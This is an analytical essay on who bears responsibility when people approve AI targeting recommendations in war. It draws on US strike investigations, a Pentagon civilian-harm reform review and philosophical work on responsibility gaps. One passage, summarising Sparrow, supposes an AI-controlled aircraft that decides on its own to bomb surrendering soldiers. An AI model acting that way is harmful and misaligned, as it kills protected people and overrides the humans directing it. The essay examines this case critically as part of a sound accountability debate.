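In April 2016 Central Command announced action against 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Investigators had found that some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but no one stood trial. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" was usually reserved for intentional acts. Critics replied that reckless acts can also be war crimes.

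The people involved in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes seem to have honestly believed they were attacking an enemy. The main difference for discipline was that the Kunduz investigators could point to rules that people had broken and a list they had failed to consult, whereas Said found no violation of law in Kabul. After Uruzgan, too, the Army reprimanded officers but tried nobody.

Even discipline may be unusual. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East. In one case in Iraq, a man was dragging an "unknown heavy object" that turned out to be a child. Neither that strike nor the others the newspaper describes alongside it led to a finding of wrongdoing.

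### The records an investigator needs

To judge the lieutenant in the example, an investigator must reconstruct what he saw and what he did with it.

| Record | What it can show | Why an investigator may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation as displayed | The label, the score, the age of the data and any warnings | The system saves only the result, or engineers have since redesigned the screen |
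| Time stamps for opening and approving each file | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, and for how long | The log records only the final click |
| The approval chain | Who approved, objected or overruled someone | People gave orders by voice or shared an account |
| The software version and a copy of its data | Whether the same inputs produce the same recommendation | Updates have overwritten them, or the supplier holds them |
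| Video, radio and text messages | What people knew, and whom they told | Staff stored them on separate systems, deleted them or classified them |
| The rules and score thresholds in force that day | What the reviewer had to check | The military won't release them |

An investigator should ask the military and its suppliers to preserve all six as soon as a report of civilian deaths arrives. Before then, procurement officers can require the system to save each screen and export its logs in a form outsiders can read.

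Good logs won't solve every problem. At the September hearing on military AI, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation, according to Military Times. The Pentagon also isn't specifically required to disclose AI's role in strikes in its annual report on civilian casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed adding this information, which would at least let legislators count the cases.

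Secrecy is another obstacle. On the day of the Kabul strike, Central Command's spokesman said there were no indications of civilian casualties. But six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon afterwards that the strike might have killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The public learned this more than a year after the decision not to punish anyone, from 66 partly redacted pages that the *New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, 2023).

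Sometimes the military says it can't find out what happened. In May 2026 the top American commander overseeing the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate some reported strikes, according to The Intercept (2026).

### The reform that was supposed to follow

The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike, but Said had recommended better procedures for countering confirmation bias and for checking whether civilians were present. In January 2022 Austin ordered a plan, based on earlier studies and investigations, to reduce civilian harm across the armed forces. The plan, published that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It included a centre of expertise, a shared database, and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets.

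The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the report gives both counts) and partly completed the rest. Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing or greatly shrinking the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had acted as though he had. By March 2025 one command had largely given up its staff and functions for this work. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which testers had found unusable. By the end of September 2025, the plan's deadline, the department had not fully met any objective.

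Two gaps matter for the lieutenant's case. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how certain intelligence must be before an officer can treat a target as positively identified. Without that standard, it is hard to show that anyone acted on intelligence that was too uncertain. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise terminology. The Joint Staff had also not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm afterwards, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer.

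The inspector general's main conclusion is that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a policy the law requires. Summaries of the review tend to overstate this. For example, Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law. The inspector general's team did its work between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war with Iran, so the review is not evidence about any particular strike in that war.

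Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, denied that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, saying that it had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires that official to oversee compliance, and left the recommendation unresolved. In August, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

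This weakens the defence of what happened after Kabul. It can be fair to fix a faulty process instead of punishing the people who worked in it, but only if someone fixes it and keeps it working.

### Does the law reach commanders already?

Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from AI itself. He reasons that weapons have never had intentions and that the person who authorises one must be able to foresee its effects, so a commander who uses a system nobody can reliably understand is already at fault. He adds that software can make responsibility clearer, because it can record the options that people rejected.

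His best example is a Navy captain who is asleep when her ship causes a collision. The Navy removes her because she is responsible for the ship even when she isn't on the bridge. By the same reasoning, the colonel could not excuse himself by saying that the lieutenant, or the software, had checked the house.

The captain's case shows that armed forces can hold a commander to a demanding standard, but it concerns removal from command, which needs no proof of a crime, so it doesn't show that a criminal court would convict the colonel. Armed forces also don't have to apply that standard to air strikes. Filler says leaders should lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. The "aggregate process breakdown" in the Kabul case sounds like that sort of failure, yet it became a reason to discipline nobody.

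Rebecca Crootof, one of the law professors who described the nine roles of a human in the loop, would make the state pay. Her first *War Torts* paper, from 2016, dealt chiefly with autonomous weapons and defined war torts as serious violations of the law of war that give rise to state responsibility. In her second *War Torts* paper, Crootof (2022) points out that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however many people it kills, and proposes that states pay for harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

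Under the later proposal, the family in the example would not need to prove what the lieutenant believed or that 20 seconds was negligent. A human approval would not make their claim easier or harder. Crootof's other main argument is that the government would have a financial reason to check old records. She wants these payments to exist alongside prosecutions, so the lieutenant and the colonel could still face trial.

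Under the proposal, someone would still have to decide whose missile it was and whether the dead were civilians. A government that had to pay for each civilian it killed would have another reason to classify the men among the dead as fighters. A rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. The states most likely to owe money are unlikely to agree to the proposal soon, given how the Geneva talks ended.

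Filler is right that existing rules let armed forces discipline commanders, but the decision often rests with other commanders, and discipline does not compensate a bereaved family. Crootof's scheme is better for the family, though it could leave the people who ran a careless review in their posts. A legislature could address both problems without a treaty by allowing some claims against its own government and giving disciplinary decisions to someone outside the command that carried out the strike. In 2021 the US Congress voted to move decisions on prosecuting murder, manslaughter and sexual assault from commanders to independent military prosecutors. The chain of command kept authority over reprimands and removals from command, the sanctions that followed Kunduz.

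## Decide whether the human's presence locates responsibility or hides it

Compensation and independent discipline would help a bereaved family, but someone would still have to decide who deserves blame when a reviewer approves a machine's mistake. With a human in the loop, the approval has a name on it. That name may lead an investigator to the person who made the important decision, but the investigator may also stop at the reviewer when someone else made it.

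### Why there might be nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for the actions of machines that learn. Matthias thinks it fair to blame people for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives. His argument goes like this:

1. A manufacturer normally tells the operator what a machine will do, for example in a manual, and in this way hands over control. The operator then answers for the results, unless the machine is faulty.
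2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control to deserve blame.
4. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.
5. Some harms will therefore have nobody who deserves the blame.

In one of his examples, a lift learns an office tower's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting.

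The third step is the weakest. The lift's manufacturer can't know which passenger will get stuck, but may know that somebody will. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people often deserve blame for risks they knew only as statistics. A bus company that knows one in ten of its buses has bad brakes can't excuse a crash by saying it didn't know which bus would fail. Armed forces can also stop their software from learning after testing it, which makes its error rate easier to know.

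In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers could not have predicted the choice, and may have warned the buyer that such things could happen. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He says that killing without such accountability treats the enemy "like vermin".

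Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to take the blame. But courts can convict a commander for sending children to fight, whatever the children then do, so a commander could likewise deserve blame for sending out a weapon that nobody can control. Sparrow could answer that this is a different wrong, and that a dead soldier's family would still have nobody to blame for the killing itself.

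His argument is about machines that really choose for themselves. He treats the autonomous weapons of his day like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. His argument therefore doesn't show that nobody is responsible when a Harpy hits the wrong radar.

### Does adding a reviewer close the gap?

Matthias rejected this answer for one of his cases, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He points out that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. Armies do have people available to review targets, but those people may have less information than the software and too little time. By his two conditions, it would be unfair to blame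 them for an error they could not have discovered, so the responsibility gap would remain even with a named reviewer.

Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He expected armed forces to drop it later, because battles would get faster and enemies would attack the radio links that human oversight depends on. The jamming of drones in Ukraine supports his prediction about radio links. He also noticed that part of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friends or enemies. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had already been in much the same position.

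Testing can make the reviewer's agreement worth even less. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, notes that developers test a weapon together with its operators and change the display or the training until the two perform well. She imagines testers who wrongly distrust the software whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then accept the correct answers. This improves the test results, but one day the object may be a real school bus, and an operator using the new display might not see it. Davidovic worries that this process creates "pretend human control", which distracts people from other ways of making weapons safer.

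A reviewer does close the responsibility gap in some cases. If the lieutenant who approved the strike on the family's house had seen children in the garden, and could have refused, it would be fair to blame him. Saying that a human was in the loop doesn't establish either condition.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another way to close the gap. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do, like someone signing a blank cheque. The family could then hold someone more senior than a lieutenant responsible. But General McKenzie said that he was fully responsible for the Kabul strike, and nobody was punished. Accepting responsibility is worth something only if somebody outside the command can hold the officer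 to it, so he should have to specify in advance what he will lose if the weapon kills the wrong people.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the system's reputation survives.

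Her most detailed case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979:

- A filter that had clogged repeatedly, without the managers fixing the problem, clogged again. Workers trying to clear it accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically.
- A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Other valves that should have let in emergency water were closed, because someone had left them that way after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this.
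- The operators had no direct reading of the level of cooling water. Their instruments suggested that there was too much, so they turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the system, but also said that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the early coverage focused much less on the people who had designed the control room, ignored the filter and cut corners on testing.

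She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, and a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel of the Uber. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The outcome fits Elish's pattern, because the only person convicted was the one closest to the crash. But investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road, so an operator who is convenient to blame can also be partly at fault.

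Military cases fit the pattern less well. The reprimands after Uruzgan reached battalion and brigade leaders, and there were none after Kabul. One explanation is that an operator makes a useful scapegoat only when an outsider, such as a prosecutor or an insurer, insists on blaming someone. An armed force that investigates itself can accept that the operator made an honest mistake and stop there, which protects the system without punishing the operator.

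Both outcomes leave the designers and managers alone, so an investigator should look for the same warning sign in each. The investigator can record what each person on the list could have changed and what happened to them afterwards. If a reviewer could have changed one approval and a manager could have changed the whole procedure, but the inquiry discusses only the reviewer, it has probably stopped too early.

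### Choices made before the reviewer sits down

Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with technology, helps explain what such an inquiry would miss. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, Suchman (2025) separates two meanings of "precision". The first is whether a weapon hits what someone aimed it at. The second, which she thinks matters more, is whether that person or building was a legitimate target. Her earlier article, *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, also questioned official claims of accuracy.

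Her argument is about precision, but it also applies to the human in the loop, because people settle much of the second question when they choose the categories, before any reviewer sees the target. According to Suchman, the staff who labelled the first 150,000 images for Project Maven used 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck". A reviewer can confirm that a picture shows a pickup truck, but the picture may not show that the truck belongs to ISIS, so a reviewer who approves the label may have checked only half of it.

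Someone also chooses the data. Lavender, for example, scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known fighters, using surveillance data that can identify a person by their phone. If the owner has lent the phone to a cousin, a reviewer who sees only the score won't know.

Finally, a command that wants a constant supply of targets has, in effect, decided how long each review will take. Suchman argues that Israel's bombardment changed the case for AI in targeting from accuracy to speed, and cites an army spokesman who said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Wilcox's doubt that an operator is separate from the machine also supports this point.

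Suchman is less convincing when she dismisses the idea that AI might identify targets better than people. In 2021, Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, called this a hypothesis "to be proven" and said there was a moral duty to pursue it. Suchman calls his reasoning magical thinking, because software reproduces the categories in its data. That is a good reason to expect certain kinds of errors, but tired people make errors too, and a fair test could show which are worse. The choices she describes also don't excuse a reviewer who notices that something is wrong and approves the strike anyway.

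### Can the people who set the limits answer for the result?

If the important choices come early, perhaps the people who make them should be responsible. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can stop it after launch. He imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations but can't reliably tell them from bulldozers. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are still operating but farmers are asleep. The officer can also limit its range, its time in the air and the signals it must detect before it attacks. If it then destroys a bulldozer, the officer took that risk knowingly and is responsible for the result, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building.

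Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and a "firing loop", in which a weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. He argues that requiring them in the firing loop for every attack would rule out many accepted missile defences.

He criticizes decision-support software much more strongly. He says an autonomous weapon used properly extends its user's will, whereas a reviewer who simply defers to a recommendation has surrendered their will to the machine. On this view, responsibility can be clearer when a weapon has nobody in the loop than when a reviewer checks every name on a target list.

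That reverses the usual official reassurance, and Wood is probably right about many real reviews. But the contrast isn't as sharp as he makes it. He considers the objection that an officer who sets parameters for targeting software is doing the same thing as one who sets limits for a weapon. He replies that people get involved only after the software produces its result. That is true of the reviewer, but the officer who chose the score threshold did so before the software ran. The reasoning that makes Wood's tank officer responsible should make this officer responsible too.

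Wood also defines control more loosely than the word suggests. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has control of the weapon and is using it with gross negligence. That keeps the blame clear, but it means that a weapon can be "under meaningful human control" even when someone is using it terribly. He also assumes that governments act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

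Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in 2018, which Wood discusses and partly rejects. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** what the system does must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

They concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, since such weapons can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies that a thermostat is under its owner's control even though it can't detect that a sick colleague is coming to a meeting and needs a warmer room. If the room is cold, the owner is at fault for forgetting to turn it up. Wood adds that no treaty requires a weapon to understand reasons.

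The thermostat is a good objection to tracking if "the system" means only the machine. If the system also includes the people and procedures around the machine, tracking is a useful test of them. A targeting process should respond when somebody learns that a building has become a school. The process at Minab did not, because an analyst's note about the changes apparently never reached the main database. Tracing also fails if the people who understood what the building was had no part in approving the strike.

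### Commanders, engineers and the white van

Filler warns that software can become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a strike was technically authorised rather than something they chose. He argues that responsibility follows authority. He holds commanders mainly responsible, and blames them for using systems they can't reliably understand. He also holds developers responsible for design flaws they could foresee, operators for judging the context, and states for the rules and institutions.

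That rule handles the responsibility gap better than Matthias does, because under it a commander's ignorance is part of the fault. It works less well when authority is unclear, as at Uruzgan, where the captain on the ground ordered the strike but officers above him could have stopped it.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would shift the focus to how systems are designed. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van. Most white vans are harmless, and no person or machine can stop every dangerous one without ever hitting a harmless one. Someone therefore has to decide how many harmless vans may be hit to stop a dangerous one. Santoro argues that officials should decide this in advance instead of leaving it to each frightened soldier. He adds that if the soldier's clues are consistent enough to be useful, engineers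 could in principle build them into a model. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong and would no longer be the main safeguard against individual mistakes.

Everyone in the chain would then be accountable, but to different degrees. An engineer who followed proper procedures and made a mistake would be less accountable than one who ignored a known fault, just as military law already distinguishes accidents from recklessness.

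This is a sensible way to divide blame, but Santoro is too optimistic about the institutions that would have to do it. Military courts don't normally try a civilian engineer in California, and her employer may be protected from lawsuits. His criticism of last-minute checks also applies only to an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator who can telephone the van's owner can get information the system lacks, and that call can still be useful when the system is better designed.

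### The case for a person at the point of force

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos defends human judgment by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

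Ramos thinks AI might have helped by spotting contradictions between the reports. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he argues that they cannot replace a soldier in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier has to work out which from the context, whereas in his view a computer only compares patterns.

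The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, because all of Ramos's human sources agreed and all were wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos knew what he had been told and could have waited, so he comes close to meeting Matthias's conditions. He could also explain his reasons to the men he had hurt, which is part of what Sparrow thinks a grieving family deserves.

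But he had the unusual advantage of hearing about his mistake on the radio at once, because the people he hit were on his own side. Civilians in a bombed house can't radio whoever bombed them. Someone who uses force and never learns what happened can't take responsibility for a mistake or avoid repeating it.

Insisting on a person when a machine would do better also has a moral downside. Filler says that a commander who refuses a more precise tool to stay free of blame accepts deaths he could have prevented. Davidovic likewise sees no clear moral difference between choosing one target and defining which targets a weapon may attack inside an area, if the information is equally good. Ramos's best reply is that the information is rarely as good in a crowded street. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and armed forces could test it in realistic exercises for each weapon and type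 of terrain.

### Whom do people actually blame?

Psychologists have asked members of the public to assign blame in hypothetical cases. These answers can predict how a jury or a newspaper might react, but can't show who deserves the blame.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's story of a weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and this reduced the blame assigned to people who worked with it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared car warning systems with and without AI. Participants regarded both as mere tools, but gave a share of the responsibility only to the one with AI. They also gave it more credit for a good result than blame for a bad one.

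These results suggest that a machine can draw blame away from its user, which is the opposite of what Elish describes. But an earlier experiment supports her. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked about crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake that killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the machine less than the person.

The findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different machines and mistakes. But an official can use either one to avoid blame after a bad strike, by emphasising how intelligent the software is or that a human made the final decision. An investigator should be suspicious of both claims, and especially of a spokesperson who praised the software before the strike and mentions only the human afterwards.

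### One reviewer, 20 seconds and a 10 percent error rate

Suppose an army uses software to pick out suspected fighters from phone records. In tests before its release, 10 percent of the names it picked were wrong. A colonel read the test report, set the score threshold, allowed 20 seconds for each review and ordered strikes on every approved name. A reviewer who never saw the report receives 90 names, checks that each belongs to a man and approves them all in half an hour. One of the men is a bus driver with no connection to any armed group, and a missile kills him at home.

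None of the writers discussed this case, but their arguments suggest the following answers.

| Account | Who should answer for the bus driver | What the reviewer's approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Possibly nobody, if no one could have known that this name was wrong | Little, because the reviewer lacked the facts |
| Sparrow | The colonel, who accepted the risk | Little, while the reviewer relies on the software's label |
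| Elish | People throughout the system, according to their control | Someone convenient to blame |
| Suchman | Those who chose the categories, data and pace | A distraction from those choices |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Someone who understood what the system was doing, probably the colonel | Nothing, unless the reviewer understood it too |
| Wood | The colonel, if setting the threshold counts as setting limits | Confusion, because the reviewer only deferred |
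| Filler | Mainly the colonel | A small share, for failing to question the software |
| Santoro | Everyone from the engineer to the colonel, according to fault | Little, because the check came too late |
| Ramos | Whoever authorised the killing | A real safeguard only if the reviewer could judge the context |

The colonel appears most often because he could be practically certain that some of the 90 men were innocent, even though he could not have known that the bus driver was one of them. The software has a 90% chance of being right about any single name, but if its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all 90 is 0.9⁹⁰, or about one in 13,000. The colonel therefore had enough knowledge to be blamed, even on Matthias's conditions, for the procedure that caused the driver's death.

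The accounts reach different conclusions when the facts change. If nobody had tested the software, Matthias would have a stronger case for a responsibility gap, while Filler would blame the colonel more, for using something he did not understand. If the reviewer had read the test report and said nothing, they would deserve some blame on nearly every account. If the reviewer had been given ten minutes and a recording of the driver's calls, Ramos's safeguard might have worked, and approving the name without listening would be a serious fault.

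Suppose the colonel removes the reviewer and lets the software send the names to the missile crews. On Wood's account, this could make responsibility clearer, because nobody could pretend that a person had checked the names. But it would not save the bus driver, and about nine of the 90 men would still be innocent, as they were when a human approved every name.
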